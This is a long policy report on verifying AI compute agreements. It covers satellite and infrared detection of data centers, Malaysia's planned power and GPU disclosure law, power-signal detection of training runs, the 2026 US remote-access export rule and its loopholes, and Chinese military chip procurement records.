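An infrared camera measures heat instead of visible light. A warehouse warms up during the day and cools at night, but a data center full of working chips may stay at nearly the same temperature around the clock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for this pattern to find data centers in use. The method would help at sites like Horinger's Building 2, which looks finished but may not be running.

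Sharper infrared images recently became available. SatVu, a commercial provider, launched its HotSat-2 satellite in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. That should be enough to see which buildings and rows of cooling equipment are warm, though one fan at the Omaha site would cover only a pixel or two. The Federation of American Scientists study lists infrared as a subject for future research, so the method has less of a track record than counting fans. Epoch AI sometimes uses infrared images from drones, but a monitor would be unlikely to be able to fly a drone over a Chinese campus.

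Heat is also weak evidence of what kind of computing a site does. According to the 2025 paper on verification, analysts probably can't distinguish an AI data center from any other data center by satellite, and other industrial buildings also run day and night.

### Whether a data center can be hidden

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argued that large sites are easy to discover because it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" that keep the equipment from overheating. The argument is strong for sites as large as Horinger. Each of its buildings took about two years to go from the first shell to full operation, and anyone could buy satellite images of them throughout.

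Using an existing building would avoid some of that exposure. According to Cleanview, one of the Colossus 2 buildings is a former logistics warehouse, and its electricity comes from a separate site. An image taken before the conversion would have shown an ordinary warehouse. But SpaceX still had to put the chillers outside, and by 2026 there were large arrays of fans next to the building.

Some designs make the cooling harder to recognize. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, though Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips get hotter. In Inner Mongolia, the Chinese company Envision plans to expand the Galaxy campus to 800 MW by the end of 2027. The campus has no conventional central chiller plants because all its servers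 share one water loop, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. A campus that large is easy to find, and its heat still has to leave the building, but an analyst using a model of ordinary chillers could get its capacity badly wrong.

Small sites are much harder to identify. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that 1,000 H100e need about 1 MW. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centers in the world that use more than 0.1 MW, and hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can have a similar steady demand. The survey finds that a site of that size can't be distinguished from the outside by its power use.

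The capacity at Horinger would fit into 81 such sites, each using about 1 MW with H100s or 2 MW with Ascends. A satellite analyst would have little chance of finding them all. But each site would need staff, power and fast network links, and training one large model across dozens of places is harder than training it in one. Running finished models is easier to spread out, because a single request needs only a few chips. So a ban on giant training sites would be easier to monitor from space than a limit on a country's total computing power.

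A government could also build underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes this as a more practical way to hide a large site than putting it under the sea, mainly because maintenance is much easier. The builders could pass off the digging as mining or civil works. The paper finds that an underwater site with 100,000 H100e is technically possible, but only under demanding conditions. A monitor has the best chance of noticing either kind of site during construction. A finished underwater site would be very hard to find, though maintenance visits might reveal it.

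Intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, and an underground data center still has to release its heat. But agencies need a reason to look in a particular place, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with information from the companies that supply data centers, and with inspections of suspicious sites. Electricity use is another possible lead, because a building that looks like a warehouse may draw far more power than a warehouse needs.

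## Malaysia's disclosure plan: what electricity use can show

Malaysia plans to look for the opposite pattern, in which a data center uses too little power for the chips it has imported. On November 12, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centers to report their electricity use and the number of GPUs they bring into the country.

### What data centers would report

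The government also wants to know where each site is, who operates it and which large cloud companies are behind it, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). Johari said that people had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and then shipped them out again. According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, he said six days later that Malaysia had not yet received evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in breach of US rules, and that he would need to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone. He may have been repeating allegations in his earlier statement.

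The reporting duty would cover only GPUs under US export controls. The Digital Ministry is drafting the bill and expects to put it before Parliament in 2027 if the government approves, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Johari did not say whether sites would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would carry out inspections.

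Malaysia's permit rule for American AI chips covers exports but not imports, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti*. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on December 1, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for the importers' names.

The government already gets some electricity data from the main utility, Tenaga Nasional. In December 2024, 19 data centers were using 434.5 MW, according to The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). By August 2026, the country's data centers were using 1,374 MW of the 2,346 MW they had contracted for, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟定数据中心自行供应水电条例*. The deputy prime minister explained that companies' actual use does not always match the demand they estimate when they apply for a supply.

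A site using half its contracted power therefore looks ordinary. But the government also plans to charge for unused reserved capacity, so an operator that booked 100 MW and used 50 would also pay for the other 50. If companies respond by booking only what they need, a half-empty data center will be easier to notice.

### How many chips a load can run

Suppose a data center declares 10,000 H200s and its meter shows a steady 14 MW. The number of busy chips that could account for this load is:

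Chips = metered power ÷ (server power per chip × utilization × IT overhead × cooling overhead)

Server power per chip is a server's maximum power draw divided by its number of GPUs. Epoch AI puts it at 1,275 watts for an H200. Utilization here means average power as a share of that maximum, and 50 to 90 percent is a reasonable assumption for a busy site. Network switches and other IT equipment add as much as 35 percent in Epoch AI's model, and cooling and other building overhead add between 10 and 70 percent.

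The middle column below uses 75 percent utilization, 14 percent for other IT equipment and 30 percent for cooling. The last column sets all three factors to their extremes at once, so the true number is probably well inside the range.

| Chip | Chips that 14 MW could run, middle values | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 15,500 | 8,300–31,300 |
| H100 or H200 | 9,900 | 5,300–20,000 |
| GB200 | 6,900 | 3,700–13,900 |
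| GB300 | 6,500 | 3,500–13,100 |

The load fits the declaration well, but it would also fit 5,300 H200s in a building with inefficient cooling, or 6,900 GB200s, which together have about 75 percent more computing power than the declared H200s.

A low reading is more informative. If the meter showed 4 MW, at most 5,700 H200s could be busy at the site, even on the assumptions most favorable to the operator. The other 4,300 would have to be idle, in storage or somewhere else.

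The smallest shortfall a monitor can notice depends on what else the monitor knows. At the middle values, the site would use 14.2 MW with all 10,000 H200s running. The monitor has reason to be suspicious only when the reading falls below the lowest load that 10,000 busy chips could produce.

| What the monitor knows | Lowest load that fits 10,000 busy H200s | Missing chips needed to go below it |
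|---|---|---|
| Chip model only | 7.0 MW | 5,100 |
| Also the IT and cooling overhead | 9.4 MW | 3,300 |
| Also average utilization, to within 10 percent | 12.8 MW | 1,000 |

As announced, the plan would put Malaysia in the top row at best. A separate meter on the IT equipment would exclude the electricity used for cooling. Utilization is harder to establish because the evidence comes from the operator's own logs. Officials could avoid relying on those logs by asking the operator to run every declared chip at full power for an hour while they watch the meter.

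All these figures apply only if the building contains nothing but the declared chips. Ordinary servers and uncontrolled GPUs, which the operator need not declare, draw power through the same meter, so their electricity use could hide the absence of thousands of H200s.

### Boxed, idle and missing chips

A chip in a box uses no electricity, so a meter reading can't show whether it is still at the site or has been sent to China. In 2024, a US official saw unopened boxes of Nvidia equipment at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia, and removing them would not have changed the reading. Data centers often receive chips well before they install them, so a new site with low electricity use may just be unfinished.

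Idle chips are a little easier to detect. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measuring an idle A100 at 63 to 96 watts, roughly a fifth of what a busy one uses. If whole servers behave the same way, a site with 5,000 busy chips and 5,000 idle ones uses as much power as a site with 6,000 busy chips and 4,000 missing, so a monitor would have to inspect the site to tell which it was.

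Even when every chip is present, total electricity use is a poor measure of how much computing took place. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the A100's energy use per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mainly because shorter numbers take less energy to multiply. If an operator declares some work in 16-bit numbers, an inspector who knows only the energy total could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in that format. The figure can exceed 1 because an A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

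That is an upper limit, which a real operator might not be able to reach, but a schedule that the researchers worked out in detail could hide 41 percent. An inspector who can also rerun the declared work and check how the chips were operating could lower the limit to about 6 percent.

### What second-by-second readings add

A monthly electricity total can't be used to tell whether chips are training a model or running one, but readings taken several times a second sometimes can. In a large training run, thousands of chips process their shares of the data at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step. Power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. These figures come from published measurements that Ko and Zhu collected in 2025. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses them as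 the basis for a simulation. At the example site, a training run that used most of the chips might make the load rise and fall by two or three megawatts every second.

Inference doesn't produce such regular swings in power use. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes GPUs switching rapidly between reading a prompt, which takes a lot of power, generating the answer, which takes less, and waiting. Requests arrive at different moments, so many of these changes cancel out across a building. Over a day, the load should rise and fall with the customers' waking hours, while a training run uses about as much power at 4 a.m. as at noon. But a chatbot with users in many time zones may also have a fairly flat load, so the daily pattern only hints at whether a site is doing training or inference.

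Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that looks for the training cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down, since one overheated chip can delay all the others. In simulated five-minute recordings, it found at least 96 percent of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of the recordings that contained no training. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detector found only about a third of training runs, because averaging over a whole cycle removes the variation in power. Billing meters normally record totals over many minutes, so Malaysia would need additional equipment.

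A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period would also trigger almost three alarms a day at a site that only runs inference, because a day has 288 such periods. Combining a whole day's recordings into one test removes most of these false alarms. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test gave three.

The best results on real hardware come from sensors much closer to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when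 the chip updated the model's parameters.

In a 2026 study that Gargiulo and Kulp discuss, Rahman and Tajdari got 98.2 percent accuracy with only one reading a second from the chip's built-in sensors. Those readings include temperature and clock speed as well as power. But the readings reach the monitor through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones. Accuracy also dropped to about 43 percent on the hardest case in which the operator disguised training as inference.

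An external meter avoids the problem of trust, but nobody has published a test of the method on a whole data center's meter. Kimpson and colleagues had no data from one because operators keep their measurements private. On the single A100 they measured, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4 percent, because a lone chip doesn't have to wait for others. The 30 percent swing occurs only when many chips work together, so small experiments cannot show how clearly it would appear on a site's meter.

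Some of the signal may not reach the meter if data centers smooth their power use. Power companies dislike large, rapid swings, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) cites industry reports on ways to reduce them. A battery that charges during each pause in computing and discharges during each burst could make the load look flat from outside. A second meter between the battery and the chips would still pick up the cycle, but if the batteries are inside the server racks, that meter has to be there too. In the simulations, halving the swing made almost no difference to detection, while removing 90 percent or more of it near one cycle a second cut detection to around half.

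Mixed workloads also make electricity use harder to interpret. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center where training and inference share the same GPUs, and finds that total demand becomes smoother but still has sudden rises and falls. Kimpson and colleagues' detector could find a training run that made up only a fifth of the AI load. But the rest of that load was smaller training jobs, so the detector might do worse in a data center that mainly serves inference customers.

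Other computing work can also look like training. The researchers tested five loads that trained no model, including a stream of inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and their classifiers labeled each one as training at least 97 percent of the time. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator what was running, but it doesn't prove that a model was being trained.

### Who has the records

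Tenaga Nasional knows how much power a building draws and how much its owner has contracted for, but not what equipment is inside. Many data centers are colocation sites, where a landlord provides space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. The landlord usually knows each tenant's electricity use because it bills them, but it may have no list of their chips. Singapore's regulators held off on efficiency rules for servers partly because some data center operators neither own nor manage their customers' machines, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI推高算力需求 3兆瓦以上数据中心须符合能效要求*.

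Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is a tenant of this kind. The trade ministry says Speedmatrix brings in its own servers and chips, so a landlord required to declare the number of GPUs on the site would presumably have to ask the company. Electricity use would then be the only figure in the declaration that did not come from the tenant, so it is worth collecting even though it gives such a wide range.

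Identifying who uses the chips is harder. A tenant that rents out computing power has customer accounts, but its landlord has no need to see them. In late November 2026 the ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China. According to the article in The Jakarta Post, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and confidentiality agreements bound most of them. He added that colocation landlords "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users of the computing capacity".

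## The US rule on remote access: who is using a rented chip

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could usually rent them in Malaysia without breaking US rules. In 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia to train a model there. Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to TechSpot, which cites the Financial Times.

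US rules clearly restricted who could receive advanced AI chips, but not who could use them over a network. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a license to send these chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company itself is in Singapore. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

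Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* explains that in May 2025 BIS told chip suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a data center trained models for Chinese companies. BIS was concerned that the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence, but it did not ban the training. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, reported that many Chinese developers trained models abroad and ran them at home because this was mostly legal, though using a shell company to hide the real customer was not.

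A month earlier, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around the controls. BIS reportedly began checking such arrangements in August.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. It puts their share of the computing power suited to training the most advanced models at a third, or about 1.2 million H100e. The Institute for Progress similarly estimates 1 million H100e for 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, the institute forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but the new rule may make that forecast obsolete.

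The two estimates are close, but both come from models. In April, ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third. It has since built a new model, so the lower figure doesn't show that Chinese companies gave up rented chips.

Cloud companies rarely disclose who rents their chips, so outsiders have to use models to estimate it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 were available to rent. Chinese customers could use a million of those without standing out.

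A few contracts have become public. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Tencent will use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia through Nscale, a British company. Tencent also has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If all of those GPUs are Blackwells, the Oracle deal alone would provide about 250,000 H100e once the chips are running, a quarter of the Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026.

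Natixis, a French bank, linked 32 percent of the data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. The share would be 63 percent if every tenant it could not identify were Chinese, so Natixis could not tell who was using nearly a third of the capacity. These figures cover ordinary data centers as well as AI ones.

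### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know the data center gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The rule also covers access by companies based in Macau and more than 20 other places, including Russia and Iran, and by any company whose ultimate parent is in one of these places.

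BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so exceeding the limit takes 758 of them, or five GB200 racks with 72 chips each, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Tencent's 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia would total 324 million TPP, 27 times the limit.

The limit counts only the computing power available to companies from the listed countries, so a huge data center without such customers doesn't need this license. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that such a low limit covers almost any AI data center, which is true if only size is considered.

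TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental appears to make no difference. A Chinese company could use 750 H100s all year without triggering the requirement, but using 800 for a single day would exceed the limit.

The limit applies to one data center or to several linked ones, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and workloads as a single system. An operator can't avoid it by giving the same customer 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings. The rule can also apply to indirect customers, for example when a Singapore firm rents chips and trains a model for a company in Shanghai, or merely supplies it with a model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

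Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects suppliers to obtain the data center's records of its customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer. If the data center refuses to provide enough information or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This addresses Grunewald and Fist's complaint that exporters had little reason to look closely at their buyers.

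The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data center in Johor begins renting 1,000 H100s to a Shenzhen company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips haven't moved, and the company holding them needs a license.

BIS also announced a stricter reading of its 2023 rule. It now maintains that suppliers have needed a license all along if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The two tests can give opposite results, as these examples show:

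| H100s in the data center | H100s used by a Chinese company | New test: over 12 million TPP | 2023 rule: over half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 (9.5 million TPP) | No license | License |
| 10,000 | 2,000 (31.7 million TPP) | License | No license |

Data centers that were already above the new limit must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17, 2027. BIS reviews each application individually, and The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that neither the criteria nor the consequences of missing the deadline are clear. The only consequence the rule mentions is "future export restrictions".

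The rule tightens the checks on foundries and also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, the monthly reports must list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the model and number of chips. BIS will now have much of the information about chip importers that Malaysia's trade minister says his government lacks.

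The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, so a Shenzhen company could still rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Chinese companies have mostly preferred to rent chips in other countries, because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

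### What each party can see

| Party | What it normally knows | What it has to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or server seller | Buyer, models, quantity, delivery address | Who rents the chips |
| Data center landlord | Each tenant's space and electricity use | What chips the tenant has, and who rents them |
| Cloud provider | Account holder, payments, chips reserved, hours | Who owns the customer, whom the customer serves, what the work is |
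| BIS | License applications, reports from suppliers | Rentals below the limit, and rentals under a false name |

The cloud provider has the best records, but they show how much computing a customer bought, not what it was used for. Suppose a customer reserves 800 H100s for 30 days and is billed for 576,000 chip-hours. An inspector can calculate that the chips could perform at most about 4 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers in that time, so the customer can't have used them to train a model that needed more. But the bill would be the same for a translation model, a video feed or a weapons simulation.

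The provider could learn more by examining the software, but customers often install their own and can encrypt their data. Electricity readings may distinguish training from inference, but they don't show what a model is for.

The rule therefore focuses on who the customer is, which a provider can check from company registers, payments and contracts. What the customer does with the chips matters mainly when it trains or supplies models for someone else, or claims the exemption for recommendation systems. Existing contracts may not give the provider the right to ask about this. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centers to ask what customers will use the chips for, ban resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off.

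### A hidden parent

Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent 2,000 H100s. The company register shows a local director and an offshore holding company. A nominee holds the offshore company's shares on behalf of a group in Shenzhen.

The rental needs a license because the ultimate parent is Chinese. A provider that looks only at the customer's address would miss this, so the rule calls for checking direct and indirect ownership and control. But here the ownership papers lead to the nominee, so the provider would need other clues, such as a Shenzhen company guaranteeing the lease or engineers regularly logging in from China.

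Without such clues, an honest provider may have no "knowledge" in the legal sense, and the chip seller would receive records of a check that found nothing. The check doesn't reveal the parent company, though it makes lying riskier and gives investigators a false statement to pursue later.

A company that split off from a Chinese business, as Megaspeed did, can be hard to classify even when its paperwork is accurate, because someone has to decide whether the former owners still control it.

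### A buyer with several providers

Suppose a Shenzhen company rents 600 H100s under its own name from each of four unrelated providers, each of which has several thousand chips. It is renting 2,400 H100s in total, or 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit. But each provider supplies only 9.5 million TPP, so without anyone lying, none of them needs a license to serve the company under the new test.

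If the company connects the four sites to work as one system, they may count as linked data centers. The providers could notice this only if they knew about one another. BIS could add up the rentals only if it obtained the customer lists, since providers below the limit don't file license applications.

This arrangement, like a network of small hidden data centers, suits inference better than training one large model. Replacing the 1.2 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent for advanced work would also take about 1,600 separate rentals of just under 758 H100s each. The limit can therefore constrain the largest developers even if smaller users get around it.

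Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises the opposite problem. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same data center, the rule doesn't make clear whether the operator must count the chips together. Counting them together would put the data center over the limit. But if each customer is counted separately, a large developer has an obvious reason to rent through several affiliates, and the provider has to find out which customers are really separate.

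### A recommendation system

The third customer is a Chinese video company that rents 3,000 H100s, about four times the limit, to choose which clips to show its users. It still needs no license if the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as WilmerHale quotes the definition. BIS considers such systems less of a security threat. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it uses and what checks the supplier made.

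The same 3,000 H100s could train a chatbot at night. The provider would see the same customer using the same number of chips for the same hours. It could not identify the chatbot work just by detecting a training run, because recommendation systems need training too. The company's line of business would not be enough either, since ByteDance runs recommendation systems and also develops language models.

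An auditor with access to the software and job records could make cheating harder, though the customer would control much of that evidence. The supplier's report to BIS would establish who had rented the chips and how many, but its account of their purpose would depend on what the customer said.

Companies may not be able to rely on the exemption for long. Katten points out that the rule's introduction appears to require operators serving recommendation systems to get a license after 90 days, while the rule itself exempts them.

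### Responses in industry, Malaysia and China

Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Financial Times. Its staff reportedly told cloud partners verbally that, under new deals, at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The requirement would keep the Chinese share just under half, the level at which BIS's reading of the 2023 rule begins to apply. But a partner with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new limit.

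Some operators will struggle to replace those customers. A Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. Natixis cites a model in which a cluster of B200s bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. Losing one large tenant, or waiting months for a license, could make such a business unprofitable.

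Lawyers have questioned BIS's legal authority over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the Commerce Department power over cloud access, but the Senate has not voted on it. WilmerHale takes BIS's earlier support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. The Carnegie Endowment argues that BIS could already restrict cloud access by attaching conditions to chip export licenses. BIS's authority is probably stronger over new shipments than over chips that other companies already own. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable".

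Malaysia has told its data centers to follow the US rules while stressing that not all of them are affected. Natixis links more than 45 percent of the country's data center capacity to China, so Malaysia has a lot at stake. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia's planned disclosure law, as announced, would not require data centers to list who rents their chips.

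China's foreign ministry responded to the accusation against Moonshot in July by saying it opposed turning technology and trade issues into political tools. Chinese companies were looking for more capacity abroad before the rule came out. HeadTopics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity* reported on November 12 that a major Chinese cloud provider was considering securing overseas chips, and that smaller developers were considering similar steps. Moonshot has also discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwells in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware. Renting those chips would also require a license, because the new test applies to data centers in every foreign country.

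### The case for and against customer checks

ChinaTalk argued in April that without customer checks the US government cannot know how China is using computing power or getting around the rules. The checks should work well for the largest known customers, Tencent and ByteDance, because they have been leasing chips openly and their providers already know who they are. A provider can also cut off a customer, whereas a smuggled server is hard to recover.

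But many of these companies were open about renting because it was legal. Now that large rentals need a license, a company that expects a refusal has a reason to use a front company or split its work into smaller rentals. So the records may become less reliable as the government starts to depend on them.

Closing the rental market could also increase smuggling. HeadTopics reported that traders were stockpiling restricted chips because they expected a crackdown. Smuggling is already lucrative, since a B300 server that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Rented chips at least stay in a building that inspectors can visit, with a provider that keeps accounts.

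Under a license requirement, BIS could still approve some rentals on condition that the provider reports the customer's use and lets officials check its records. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more applications a year, compared with the 30,500 it processed in 2025. But reviewing a single application properly may mean examining hundreds of customers and their owners.

It is also unclear how strictly the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government, and ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule. The February deadline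 will be an early test, because providers such as Nscale will need licenses to keep their largest Chinese customers.

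## Chinese military and university buyers: why a chip's purpose is hard to see

Chinese universities and military units publish tenders (invitations to bid for a contract) and often announce who won. A notice may give the chip model, the budget and occasionally the purpose. Researchers and reporters have searched thousands of these records for restricted American chips. The records are the best public evidence of military end use, but many show only that a buyer wanted the chips.

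### University purchases

C4ADS, the nonprofit that traced chip shipments through Southeast Asia, also examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in that time, for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The buyers were in six cities, from Beijing to Kunming. They often bought from regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. Many also included the chips in large orders with other goods, where a US regulator would have trouble noticing them.

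Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry, according to C4ADS. These ties are weaker evidence of military use than they seem, because nearly all of China's leading universities are public, and an institution's link to a defense company doesn't show which department got the chips.

Some of the documents state a purpose. A research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University wanted ten gaming cards and two A800s, a version of the A100 made for China, to control a container terminal remotely. It had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS notes that the university has supplied a ship design institute owned by a state defense group. That link is a reason to ask questions, but port automation is also work one would expect from a maritime university.

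Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is more than 10,000 times what those chips would provide. The contracts are therefore useful for studying particular buyers but not for estimating a total.

Reporters have found similar purchases by universities much closer to the military. Reuters identified four universities that had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips in the previous year (Baptista, 2026). Two of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that do a lot of defense research. Harbin bought eight A100s and Beihang bought four. It is unclear how the servers reached the four universities. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least seven universities that support the armed forces were seeking access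 to H200s.

In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with a database of procurement awards. At least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations on the Entity List because of military ties. The awards didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products, or that the winners delivered anything. Nvidia replied that joining its partner network does not mean a company receives products from Nvidia.

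### Military requests

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown's CSET, is the largest study of tenders by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger collection, then read many of them by hand. Units wanted help choosing targets, tools for making and detecting deepfakes, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, which suggests the projects were experiments. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

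The study can't show which projects worked or whether the PLA adopted them. It also doesn't cite individual notices, because they are sensitive and no longer online, so readers can't easily check the examples.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a later article by two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, describes a PLA laboratory's request in May 2025 for 16 H100s to do "electromagnetic-characterization" and "infrared-characterization" modeling. This probably means predicting how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. Two months later, another notice was for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which could be for weapons design or many other things. The researchers found hundreds of requests for American AI hardware from 2023 to 2026, but they say they can't tell from the documents how much of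 it the PLA uses.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Over 540 of the records name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177 of them, the A800 in 70 and the H100 in 58. Few tenders show what the chips are for as clearly as one from January 2024, in which a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force asked for A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

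The title of WireScreen's announcement overstates the evidence. As The Wire China points out, the records do not show whether the restricted chips reached the military. The number of records also does not equal the number of chips, since one contract can cover many servers and a unit may repeat a tender that failed. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 machines at the National University of Defense Technology. That is roughly $116,000 per machine, less than half the price of the servers in the smuggling cases, so many of the machines may have had older chips or no AI chips.

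Nvidia called it "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and said China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. The requests are evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips, but they don't show how much the PLA depends on them.

### What the records leave out

Classified purchases do not appear in public tenders, and the most sensitive programs are the most likely to be classified. The PLA seems to publish tenders partly to attract commercial companies that haven't worked for it before, so they probably overrepresent small trials relative to major systems. Some published notices also conceal the buyer's name.

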